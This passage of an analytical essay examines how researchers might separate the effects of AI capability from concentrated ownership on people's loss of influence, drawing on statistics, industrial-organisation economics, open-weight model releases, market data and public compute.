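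If the loss requires both high AI capability and concentrated ownership, either spreading ownership or restricting capability would cut it from 50 to 10. If only one of these causes matters, only the policy aimed at that cause would help.

Finding industries with capable AI and wide ownership would help a great deal. A loss of 50 there would rule out the explanations that depend on concentrated ownership. A loss of 10 would rule out capability as a sufficient cause, but it could not show whether concentrated ownership causes harm alone or only in combination with capable AI. To determine that, researchers would also need industries with weak AI and concentrated ownership.

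### When capability and ownership are almost inseparable

Real data are unlikely to leave two cells completely empty. Moonshot, for example, has a model that scores about as well as Meta's, probably with much less compute. But a few exceptions to a strong correlation may not be enough to separate the effects.

One danger is *omitted-variable bias*, which arises when a study leaves out a cause that is correlated with the one it includes. Suppose a researcher rescales every variable so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. If the study includes ownership but omits capability, and the relationships are linear, then:

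apparent ownership effect = true ownership effect + (true capability effect × correlation)

Suppose capability has a true effect of 0.6 on lost influence, ownership has none, and the correlation between capability and ownership is 0.95. A study that omitted capability would find an ownership effect of 0 + (0.6 × 0.95) = 0.57, almost as large as capability's true effect. If the true effects were swapped, a study that omitted ownership would find a capability effect of 0.57.

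Including both variables removes this bias but makes the estimates much less precise, because only the few cases in which capability and ownership diverge contain information about their separate effects. The *variance inflation factor* measures this loss of precision. For two causes with correlation *r*, it equals 1/(1 − *r*²). The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is multiplied by the square root of that factor.

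The next table applies this to an invented study of 100 independent cases, with the same true effects of 0.6 for capability and zero for ownership. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval that a typical study would report for the ownership effect.

| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error | Typical range for the ownership effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.16 to 0.16 |
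| 0.95 | about 10 | 0.26 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 0.99 | about 50 | 0.57 | −1.1 to 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the study could not rule out an ownership effect nearly as large as the true capability effect. Matching the precision achieved with no correlation would take about 1,000 cases, or about 5,000 at a correlation of 0.99. The earlier comparison of frontier capability covered only eight developers. Observing each of them every year would add fewer independent cases than observations, because a company's position depends heavily on its position the year before.

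The same study could still estimate the *combined* effect quite well. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical range for the sum of the two effects is about 0.44 to 0.76. Frontier data can therefore show that people lose influence where capability and concentration rise together, if the study accounts for other causes, but they are much less useful for estimating how much of the loss comes from each.

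Analysts sometimes respond to a high variance inflation factor by dropping one of the variables. The remaining estimate looks much more precise, but omitted-variable bias returns. For example, a researcher who drops capability attributes its effect to ownership.

Measurement error makes the two effects harder to separate, even with unlimited data. Suppose again that only capability matters and that the correlation is 0.95, but that random error makes up 10% of the variation in measured capability. If the researcher measures ownership perfectly and includes both variables, the estimated effects are about 0.30 for capability and 0.30 for ownership. Half the estimated effect goes to ownership because it tracks true capability so closely that it corrects for some of the error in the capability measure. Benchmark indices such as Epoch AI's certainly contain some error, so a study could find equal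 effects when only one of the two variables matters.

Errors in measuring ownership would likewise bias the results toward capability. Ownership is probably harder to measure than capability, so frontier studies may be more likely to understate the effect of ownership than overstate it, though nobody has measured the two errors well enough to be sure.

### Why there may be no share due to each cause

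Suppose researchers somehow overcame these problems and filled in all four cells. If people lose influence only when capability and concentration of ownership are both high, there would still be no general way to say what share of the loss is due to each.

In the "both are needed" row of the example, either making ownership wide or making capability low would alone reduce the loss by 40 points. Each cause is responsible for the whole increase in the sense that removing it would prevent the increase. Adding the two effects therefore gives 80 points, twice the actual increase.

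The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this problem in a debate about genes and environment (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, 1974). When two bricklayers build a wall together, a count of each man's bricks shows how much each contributed. No such count works when one man only prepares mortar for the other, because comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick does not show who built more of the wall.

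Researchers often try to avoid the difficulty with *analysis of variance*, a method that divides the differences between cases among their possible causes. Lewontin objected that researchers who do this are answering a different question. He called such an analysis "local" because its result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population, so it can change even if the way they work stays the same.

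The share of variation attributed to each cause can depend heavily on how common that cause is. Suppose people lose extra influence only in industries that both use highly capable AI and have concentrated suppliers. If half of all industries use highly capable AI, 90% have concentrated suppliers, and the two are uncorrelated, analysis of variance would attribute about 82% of the variation in lost influence to capability, 9% to ownership and 9% to their combination. If 90% used highly capable AI and half had concentrated suppliers, the shares for capability and ownership would swap, although the causal relationship would be the same. In both cases, the combination would seem to matter little, even though nobody loses extra influence without it.

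Mertens and colleagues attribute between 14% and 34% of the variation in performance to developers, depending on which group of models they analyze. These estimates are not wrong, but they depend too much on the sample to be a fixed measure of how much developers matter.

Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the AI example, if half of industries have high capability and half have concentrated ownership, again with no correlation between the two, the variance in lost influence is 300. If ownership became concentrated everywhere, it would no longer vary, but the variance in lost influence would rise to 400 because capability would make a difference in every industry instead of only half of them.

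Dividing the total between the two causes makes sense only if their effects are *additive*, meaning that capability makes the same difference under every kind of ownership. If both empty cells were 30, for example, each cause would account for half of the 40-point increase. But researchers cannot safely infer additivity from finding little interaction in the frontier data. Those data cover a very narrow range of cases, and Lewontin warned that a narrow range usually hides much of the interaction.

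Lewontin wanted biologists to study what they call the *norm of reaction*, a table showing the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. A completed four-cell table would do the same for AI. A government could use it to work out what a particular change would achieve under present conditions, which makes it more useful than a general percentage, but it is also harder to obtain. In 1974 Lewontin noted that little such evidence existed even for animals and plants, whose genes and environments experimenters can control.

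### The same dispute in economics

Economists have argued over a similar problem since the 1950s. In 1951, Joe Bain found that industries dominated by a few firms tended to earn higher profits. Many economists took this as evidence that concentration caused the higher profits by giving firms *market power*, the ability to keep prices above cost because customers have few alternatives.

Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, offered another explanation, that concentration and high profits appear together because both come from efficiency. Firms with lower costs or better products earn more and also grow large. In AI, capability corresponds to efficiency, since a developer with a better model may attract more customers and drive out its rivals.

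Demsetz found a comparison for which the two explanations predicted different results. According to Essential Scholars (2023), the idea came from a remark he heard in Chicago that General Motors, by far the largest American car maker, was the only one making money. If a lack of competition kept car prices high, smaller manufacturers should have profited too, whereas if General Motors was simply more efficient, only it would do well. Demsetz therefore looked at the profits of large firms within concentrated industries, instead of only comparing industry averages.

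The test was an improvement, but it could not fully separate the explanations. A large firm might earn more than its small rivals because it has exclusive contracts or a famous brand, and these can be sources of market power as well as signs of success. Peltzman (1977), in *The Gains and Losses From Industrial Concentration*, tried to measure both effects. He concluded that concentration had some effect on prices but a far larger effect on costs.

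To help distinguish the two explanations, Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon worked out what else should happen in an industry under each in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019). If efficient firms are growing, productivity should rise, prices should fall, weaker firms should close and the leaders should keep investing. If barriers are protecting the leaders, concentration should go with higher prices, weaker productivity growth and less investment.

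They found that US industries in the 1990s mostly fitted the efficient pattern. After 2000, the correlations with prices and productivity reversed, investment weakened and leading firms kept their positions for longer. They concluded that barriers to competition had become the main explanation. They also stress that a firm can become more efficient and better protected at the same time, so the tests can show which pattern predominates but cannot assign each firm to one.

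They supported their conclusion by comparing countries. Profits and concentration had risen in the United States but stayed roughly stable in Europe, although industries in both places use similar technology, so technology alone could not explain the American trend. This resembles comparing equally capable AI under different ownership, and it is probably the most useful part of their study for separating the effects of capability from those of ownership.

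However, the comparison depends on how one measures concentration. *Intangibles and Industry Concentration* (Bajgar, Criscuolo and Timmis, 2026) builds new measures covering 11 European countries, Japan and the United States from 2002 to 2017. It finds that changes in concentration were strongly related to investment in intangible assets, such as data and innovation. This gives technology a larger role in explaining concentration, although intangible assets can also keep competitors out.

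### Studies of single industries and mergers

Many economists now prefer to study one industry in detail. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites several economists who warn against inferring market power from concentration alone. Miller's *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (2024) reviews long-run studies of six American industries and finds that technology drove most of the changes. None of the studies identifies weak antitrust enforcement (a failure to stop harmful mergers or conduct) as a major cause of greater market power.

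Cement is the most instructive example for AI. Between 1974 and 2019, producers replaced old kilns with *precalciner* kilns, which use less fuel and have much greater capacity. Fewer plants could then supply the same customers, and many closed. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, rose from 2,171 to 2,895 in a typical county. Markups, the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit, rose by about 5%, but average prices did not meaningfully increase.

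Miller and his co-authors simulated the cement market and introduced the changes one at a time. Plant closures and mergers raised markups, while the new kilns lowered prices. But Miller notes that the kilns may well have caused the closures, in which case the higher markups were partly an indirect effect of technology. As with AI, how much of the increase to attribute to concentration depends on whether one treats it as a separate cause or as a mediator.

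New technology does not always lead to concentration. In steel, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces displaced many large mills. Because these *minimills* were efficient at a smaller scale, more firms could compete, and markups fell. If cheap, efficient models became good enough for most work, the AI industry might develop more like steel than cement.

Miller warns that his six industries are not representative, since economists chose them partly for their good data. Baker and Scott Morton challenge his interpretation. In an earlier review, they concluded from several kinds of evidence that market power in the United States had been growing for decades, even if some of the increase in markups was harmless.

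The broad evidence is disputed. De Loecker and colleagues estimated in 2020 that average US markups had risen from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu, 2026) found that this result depended on unreported restrictions that dropped 27% of the observations. With all the data, markups rose less until late in the period, and finance and insurance firms accounted for almost all of the increase. De Loecker and colleagues have responded, and Benkard and colleagues have written a rejoinder.

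Mergers offer a sharper comparison, because ownership changes on a known date while the products may stay the same for a time. Miller cites a study of mergers between 2006 and 2017 which found that, on average, prices rose by 1.5% and quantities fell by 2.3%. If prices had risen because the merged firms improved their products, customers would more likely have bought the same amount or more.

Mergers between technology companies are harder to interpret. *M&As, Innovation and Superstar Firms* (2025) followed 8,314 listed companies from 2008 to 2020 and compared those that bought patent-holding firms with those that had not yet bought one or never did. The acquisitions raised the buyers' markups by 2% on average. But a company that buys a patent-holding firm gains technology as well as control, so the increase could come from a better product, less competition or both. The same problem would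 arise if an AI company bought a rival and merged their research teams.

To separate the effects, *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism* fits a model of the whole economy to data on markups, costs and how workers move between firms. It finds that changes in technology and in the number of potential competitors are both necessary to explain the data. This result relies on the model's assumptions about how firms compete, and different assumptions could give each cause a different share of the changes.

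These methods would need adapting to study human influence. Economists usually ask whether customers pay more or get worse products. AI could become cheaper and better while workers lost their bargaining power, so evidence that concentration is efficient would not show that people had kept their influence.

Early evidence on AI and competition is also consistent with both Bain's and Demsetz's explanations. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, finds that markups grow faster at firms with AI-related patents, especially in information technology. It also finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. Either better products or patents that keep rivals out could explain both patterns.

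## Using open-weight releases to separate the two

When a developer publishes a model's weights, control of the model spreads while its capability stays the same. An open-weight release is therefore the closest thing researchers have to the missing case of highly capable AI under wide ownership. It is an imperfect substitute because a release spreads only some kinds of control and developers decide which models to release.

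### What a release changes

Before a release, one company decides who may use a model and on what terms. Afterwards, anyone with enough chips can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards, although some licences restrict commercial use. Users can also keep running it if the developer raises prices or shuts down its own service. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of two such releases, the economist Marco Taboga points out that once the weights are public, the cost of renting chips limits what any seller can charge. That weakens the hold-up problem Carvalho describes, in which a firm that depends on one AI supplier has to accept that supplier's terms.

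Releasing a model's weights does not change who trained it or what they trained it to pursue. The developer keeps its chips, its customers and its right to keep the next model closed. Most customers also want things that do not come with the weights. Taboga lists the software that calls the model and handles its errors, tools such as web browsers, a source of current information, computers that respond quickly, and contractual promises about security and reliability.

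Outsiders usually cannot rebuild the model from scratch either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Some public projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, publish more.

An open-weight release mainly spreads control of the weights, which are one of the four layers of ownership. It doesn't change who controls the chips or the company's votes, and its effect on distribution depends on whether customers switch.

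### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models, so a fair comparison has to allow for the gap. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open model trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Other estimates range from three to ten months. They include tests of hacking skill by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), in which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap in days.

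| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber tasks, UK AISI | Open model from June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
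| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model), Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open model), Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Part of the spread comes from how researchers define catching up. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close. It reports a lag of only four months because it counts a near tie as catching up. It re-estimates the index many times on random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as caught up with an older closed one if it wins in at least 5% of those estimates. If the open model needed a strictly higher score, the average lag would be six months.

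The lag between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. Measurements taken on release day therefore understate the average lag.

Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. This fits the evidence that their makers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, so Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

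The type of task also makes a large difference. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world on general benchmarks when it launched in July 2026. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much wider gap in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tests of attacking a browser's software, K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

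A researcher who matches an open and a closed model on a general index may therefore be comparing quite different systems. It is safer to match them on the tasks through which AI affects the outcome. A study of office workers' bargaining power should match the models on tests of office work, even if they differ in hacking ability.

The lag also helps researchers, because capability arrives first under one owner and a similar capability becomes widely available some months later. If workers lose bargaining power when the closed model arrives and regain it after the open equivalent appears, ownership is the more likely cause. If they regain nothing, the result favours the design-driven account. But many measures of influence change slowly. For example, a union that negotiates wages once a year might not negotiate at all between the two releases.

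### Bond markets and 47 model releases

Nobody has yet run that test on human influence, but one study has compared open and closed releases using bond markets. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It measures changes in bond yields, the annual returns investors would earn by buying bonds at current prices and holding them to maturity.

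Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had already found that long-term US yields fell around major AI releases, but almost all the models in their sample were closed. Björkegren added open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. He followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after, because news often leaks early and investors may need time to understand a model.

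These 31-day windows overlap so much that an average business day falls within about two of them. Björkegren therefore estimated the effects of open and closed releases together, using a regression of this form:

change in yield on a given day = *μ* + sum of *α*ₛ for open releases + sum of *β*ₛ for closed releases + error

Here *μ* is the average daily trend, and *s* counts business days from a release. If a day falls three days after an open release and ten days before a closed one, the regression models that day's change as *μ* + *α*₃ + *β*₋₁₀, plus error. Adding up all 31 values of *α* gives the total movement around an average open release, relative to the trend. Adding up the values of *β* does the same for closed releases.

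By the end of the window, the yield on 30-year government bonds had risen by about 0.13 percentage points around open releases and fallen by about 0.18 around closed ones. The difference of 0.30 points is large, and chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain, since chance alone would produce a similar result about 6% of the time. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern, and inflation-protected bonds a weaker one.

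When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at advances in capability could have concluded that investors did not react to them.

Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese, so he checked whether these differences could explain the result. He divided the releases by benchmark score, by distance from the frontier and by whether forecasters changed their predictions for human-level AI. He also compared Chinese open models with other open models. None of these factors consistently explained the movements in yields, and the difference between open and closed models mattered most.

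Separating the two causes requires this kind of comparison, but the sample is small. Björkegren made each division separately, so he did not compare open and closed models that were otherwise alike. The benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to a model's economic importance.

The difference between open and closed releases held up in several other checks. Björkegren reassigned the release dates at random 5,000 times, used shorter and longer windows, and adjusted for economic news. In some of these tests, he could no longer distinguish the rise around open releases from the ordinary trend. The difference between open and closed releases was no longer statistically significant in some tests that left out a few releases.

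The timing of releases also weakens Björkegren's causal interpretation, which requires release dates to be unrelated to anything else that moves yields. Around two-thirds of the fall in 30-year yields associated with closed releases had happened by the day before the release. Leaks could explain this, but so could unrelated events if companies tend to launch closed models at particular times. The regression also has to separate the effects of releases that nearly coincide. For example, OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later.

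Even if the effect is real, yields measure investors' expectations, not human influence. Their direction also does not show whether investors expect AI to be good or bad for people. Under the economic theory behind the study, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect either great abundance or human extinction, because both make saving less valuable. Yields might also rise because open models lead more companies to borrow money for their own AI projects. The study gives some reason to think that investors care who can use a model as well as how capable it is.

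### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compares two Chinese open-weight models that came close to the frontier, DeepSeek's R1 (published on 20 January 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (launched on 16 July 2026). US share prices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
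| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million *tokens* (word fragments) that R1 produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, although analysts later doubted the figures. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell.

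Kimi K3 was not nearly as cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 mainly as one more supplier at the existing price. That was bad news for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which also sell models close to the frontier. Alibaba develops such models too, but it has a cloud business and a large customer base to fall back on.

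Other events make these figures unreliable estimates of the releases' effects. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing semiconductor companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not try to isolate the effect of either model, and he warns that the true effects could be larger or smaller than the observed falls. The contrast between Zhipu AI and Alibaba is more informative than the fall in the whole market, since a war or a general revaluation would not obviously hurt one Chinese AI developer so much more than another.

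Taboga's measurement period also ended too early, on 17 July, before outsiders could run K3 themselves. Moonshot had opened its own service on 16 July but scheduled the weights for release by 27 July. Investors were reacting to a capable new model and a promise to share it, so the price changes cannot show the effect of people actually gaining control of the model.

Staged launches like this could still be useful because capability becomes available on the first date and control spreads on the second. A researcher could look for changes in customers' contracts or suppliers' prices after the second date, when the model's capability had not changed. But eleven days is a short gap, and customers who expect the weights may start renegotiating before the release.

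R1 is harder to use in this way because it was both open-weight and very cheap. If small firms gained bargaining power after its release, the reason might be that they could run the model themselves or that AI had become cheap. A closed model at the same price would also have made AI cheap, but firms could not have run it themselves.

### Token shares and spending shares

Open models have taken a large share of AI use in some markets. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests from software developers to many models. Taboga uses OpenRouter's data to estimate how much of this traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

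| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US labs' closed models, trillion tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two-thirds, but their volume grew almost fortyfold because the whole market expanded so quickly. Nearly all the fall in share came in the first half of 2026, at least a year after R1. A study that compared the months just before and after R1 would have missed this decline, and one that compared January 2025 with July 2026 might wrongly attribute the effects of many later models to R1.

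Spending has shifted much less. The software company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 36% of the service's tokens in July 2026 but only 8.6% of spending. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens.

The gap between token share and spending share was even wider earlier in the year. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April 2026 to 17% in May, but its share of spending that month was only about 1%. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens and received less than 4% of spending. Customers then began using Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for more expensive work, which helps explain why open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July.

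The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of concentration. Anthropic alone would contribute about 900 points to a Herfindahl index of token shares and about 4,200 to an index of spending shares. The market therefore appears to have several strong suppliers when measured by tokens, but one dominant company when measured by spending.

Tokens may be the better guide to whose models write what people read, but spending is more relevant to the cycle in which revenue pays for compute and compute improves capability. Measured by spending, open releases had barely weakened the leading companies by July 2026, when the four largest frontier labs on Vercel's service still took 89% of spending, down from at least 93% in earlier months.

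Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts, and its open-weight category covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Other companies can also host DeepSeek's weights, so DeepSeek's share of tokens overstates how much it controls.

These services also attract customers who find it easy to switch. Vercel describes changing models on its gateway as a one-line edit. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled just over one trillion tokens a day, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's own developer service handled about 8.6 trillion. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic may be much slower to switch.

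Usage shares also change quickly. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models reached a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August. Fortune (2026) reports that in data from the payments company Ramp, which cover a broader range of American businesses, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. This is only indirect evidence of a shift to open models, since some of the cheaper models were closed.

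Distribution may even become more concentrated as control of the weights spreads. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. In the same month, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter.

### A worked example of the effect per unit

An invented example shows how a researcher might estimate the effect of ownership from a release, and how easily the estimate could be wrong. Suppose the researcher scores ownership concentration in an industry from 0 to 1 and loss of influence from 0 to 100. After a release, concentration falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and loss of influence falls from 50 to 45. If nothing else changed, then:

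effect of ownership = 5 / 0.3 ≈ 17 points per unit of concentration

But something else probably did change. Some employers could not afford the closed model, or could not send it confidential data. The release lets them automate work for the first time, which weakens their employees' bargaining position. Suppose this wider access to capability adds 4 points to the loss of influence. The change in ownership must then have removed 9 points to leave a net fall of 5:

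effect of ownership = (5 + 4) / 0.3 = 30 points per unit

The first estimate is only slightly more than half the true effect. The estimate could also be too high. If workers used the free model to understand their contracts and negotiate better, wider access might reduce the loss by 2 points. Ownership would then account for only 3 of the 5 points, or 10 per unit.

The estimates depend just as much on how ownership is measured. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 might be right for the weights, but if the same few cloud companies still run the model for everyone, overall concentration might have fallen only to 0.8. Dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.3 would triple every estimate. A researcher who treats a release as a complete change of ownership will therefore understate how much ownership matters.

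One way to estimate the effect of wider access is to compare industries that had different access before the release. Where most employers already used an equally capable closed model, the release changes who controls AI without making it more capable. If loss of influence falls by 9 points in those industries and by 5 in industries that previously had no such model, the 4-point difference is an estimate of how much the new access added to the loss.

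The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have responded alike. Early adopters may be more technically skilled and better able to run the open model. They may also have built so much around their old supplier that they do not switch. Either difference would change how far ownership spreads.

Even a good estimate would measure only the effect of concentrated ownership when AI is capable (*b* + *c* in the four-cell example), because the released model is highly capable. That is enough to judge whether spreading control of today's models would help, but not whether concentrated ownership would do harm if AI were weak.

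### Developers choose which models to open

Researchers do not control open-weight releases, but a good natural experiment also needs an event unrelated to other causes of the outcome. Developers choose their releases for commercial reasons, which may be related to those causes.

Whether a company releases a model's weights often depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about 9 points below GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI launched the same week. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, when its best score was 133. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which scored about 155, and kept the weights closed. These are only two companies, but their releases suggest why a simple comparison of open and closed models would again confuse ownership with capability.

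The choice can also depend on how easily customers could leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical model with an established AI developer, a company that builds products on its system, and a rival that arrives later. The product company gradually learns how to get good results from the developer's system, and some of that knowledge is useless with the rival's.

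If this learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it does best by being fully open, which encourages use, and charging a high fee while it can. With stronger learning, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, the developer lowers its fee and becomes more open again, because experience is enough to keep the customer from leaving.

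This creates a problem of reverse causation. In this theory, a developer might be fully open because its customers were already free to leave. Finding that customers of fully open developers have more bargaining power would therefore not by itself show that openness gave it to them.

Xu and colleagues also find that requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that had kept its fee low to build a lasting relationship with a customer may raise it, since it no longer expects the customer to stay. The effects of voluntary releases may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of forcing companies to publish their weights. Their finding comes from a simplified theory and depends on how much of a customer's experience carries over to rival systems.

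Leaks avoid some of these problems because the developer does not choose them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them on 3 March, and Meta initially tried to have the copies taken down. But eleven days after the leak, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and Anthropic launched its first Claude model, so anyone studying the leak would have to separate its effects from those of the two launches.

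Competitors may also respond to a release. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index, a general measure of capability. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence confirms it. If a release prompts better or cheaper closed models, it also affects customers who never use the open model. Those customers are then no longer an unaffected control group, and comparing them with users of the open model could hide much of the release's effect.

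### Who can run the largest models

Permission to run a model is of little use without the computers to run it on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion *parameters*, the learned numbers that make up its weights. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, leaving no room for the computation itself. Even Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its available computing capacity.

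Small organisations can rent chips to run an open-weight model or pay a company to host it, but they then depend on a cloud provider instead of the model's developer. That may still improve their position, because several hosts can compete to run the same weights. But publishing weights doesn't reduce the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute. A release can shift power from model developers to chip owners without giving much of it to ordinary people.

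Smaller open models spread control further but are less capable. Mozilla estimates that the best model able to run on a single server scores ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the best model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. K3 scored 57 on the same index. Small models do catch up to earlier frontier models over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier of a year earlier or less.

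A researcher therefore has two imperfect cases to work with. The largest open models are close to the frontier, but few organisations can run them independently. Far more people can run the smallest models, but these are less capable. Comparing the two would help. If people keep more influence with small models than with large ones, the reason could be wider control or lower capability. If they keep no more, then neither wider control nor lower capability has made much difference.

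Practical difficulties matter as well as hardware. In a survey that Mozilla commissioned, more developers used open models than closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, where a product or business relies on them. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or compute. Download counts would not show this, so a study should measure who runs an open model and who could switch to one at short notice.

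### Distillation ties open models to closed ones

Some open models may owe part of their capability to closed ones. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. How the companies used the data remains disputed, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using any of it in Kimi K3.

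Distillation complicates the comparison because it can carry a closed model's design into an open one. Suppose a company trains its assistant to flatter users, and an independent developer distils that assistant into a new model and publishes the weights. The open model might flatter users too, even though it has a different owner. A researcher could then conclude that flattery is a feature of capable AI, when it began as one company's choice.

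It also means that widely owned AI may depend on the few dominant companies it competes with. If a government broke up the frontier labs and their successors trained weaker models, open developers would have less to copy. Today's releases show the effects of open models alongside a concentrated frontier, which may differ from their effects without one.

There are limits to what distillation can copy. Taboga notes that a model trained to imitate another sees mainly the situations its teacher encountered. After making a mistake of its own, it may face a situation for which it has no example. If each step carries an independent chance *ε* of departing from what the teacher would do, then over *T* steps:

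chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If a distilled model has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher at each step, it will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Not every departure ruins the result, and further training can teach a model to recover. But a distilled model could match its teacher on short benchmark questions and still be much worse at long projects. Closed labs can make copying harder by hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, which is often more useful for training than the final answers.

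If closed labs succeeded in blocking distillation, researchers could see how much open models depend on it. If open models then fell much further behind on both public and private benchmarks, that would suggest strong dependence. If the lag stayed at a few months, researchers could more confidently treat open models as an independent source of capable AI.

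## Using public compute to separate the two

Public compute is computing power that governments pay for and allocate to researchers or public projects. It changes who controls the chips, whereas publishing a model's weights leaves the same few companies in control of them. With enough public compute, universities and public bodies could build capable systems without raising private capital. AI capability could then rise without private ownership becoming more concentrated, and researchers could check whether people keep more influence where these systems are used.

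Public compute can separate the two effects only if it makes a real difference to what its users can produce, and if governments supply enough to train a capable model. The separation also depends on whether public ownership spreads control or only transfers it to the state.

### How XSEDE rationed supercomputer time

The best evidence on what public compute achieves comes from XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers that the National Science Foundation funded from 2009 to 2022. In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) studied 711 projects that received XSEDE time from 2015 onwards.

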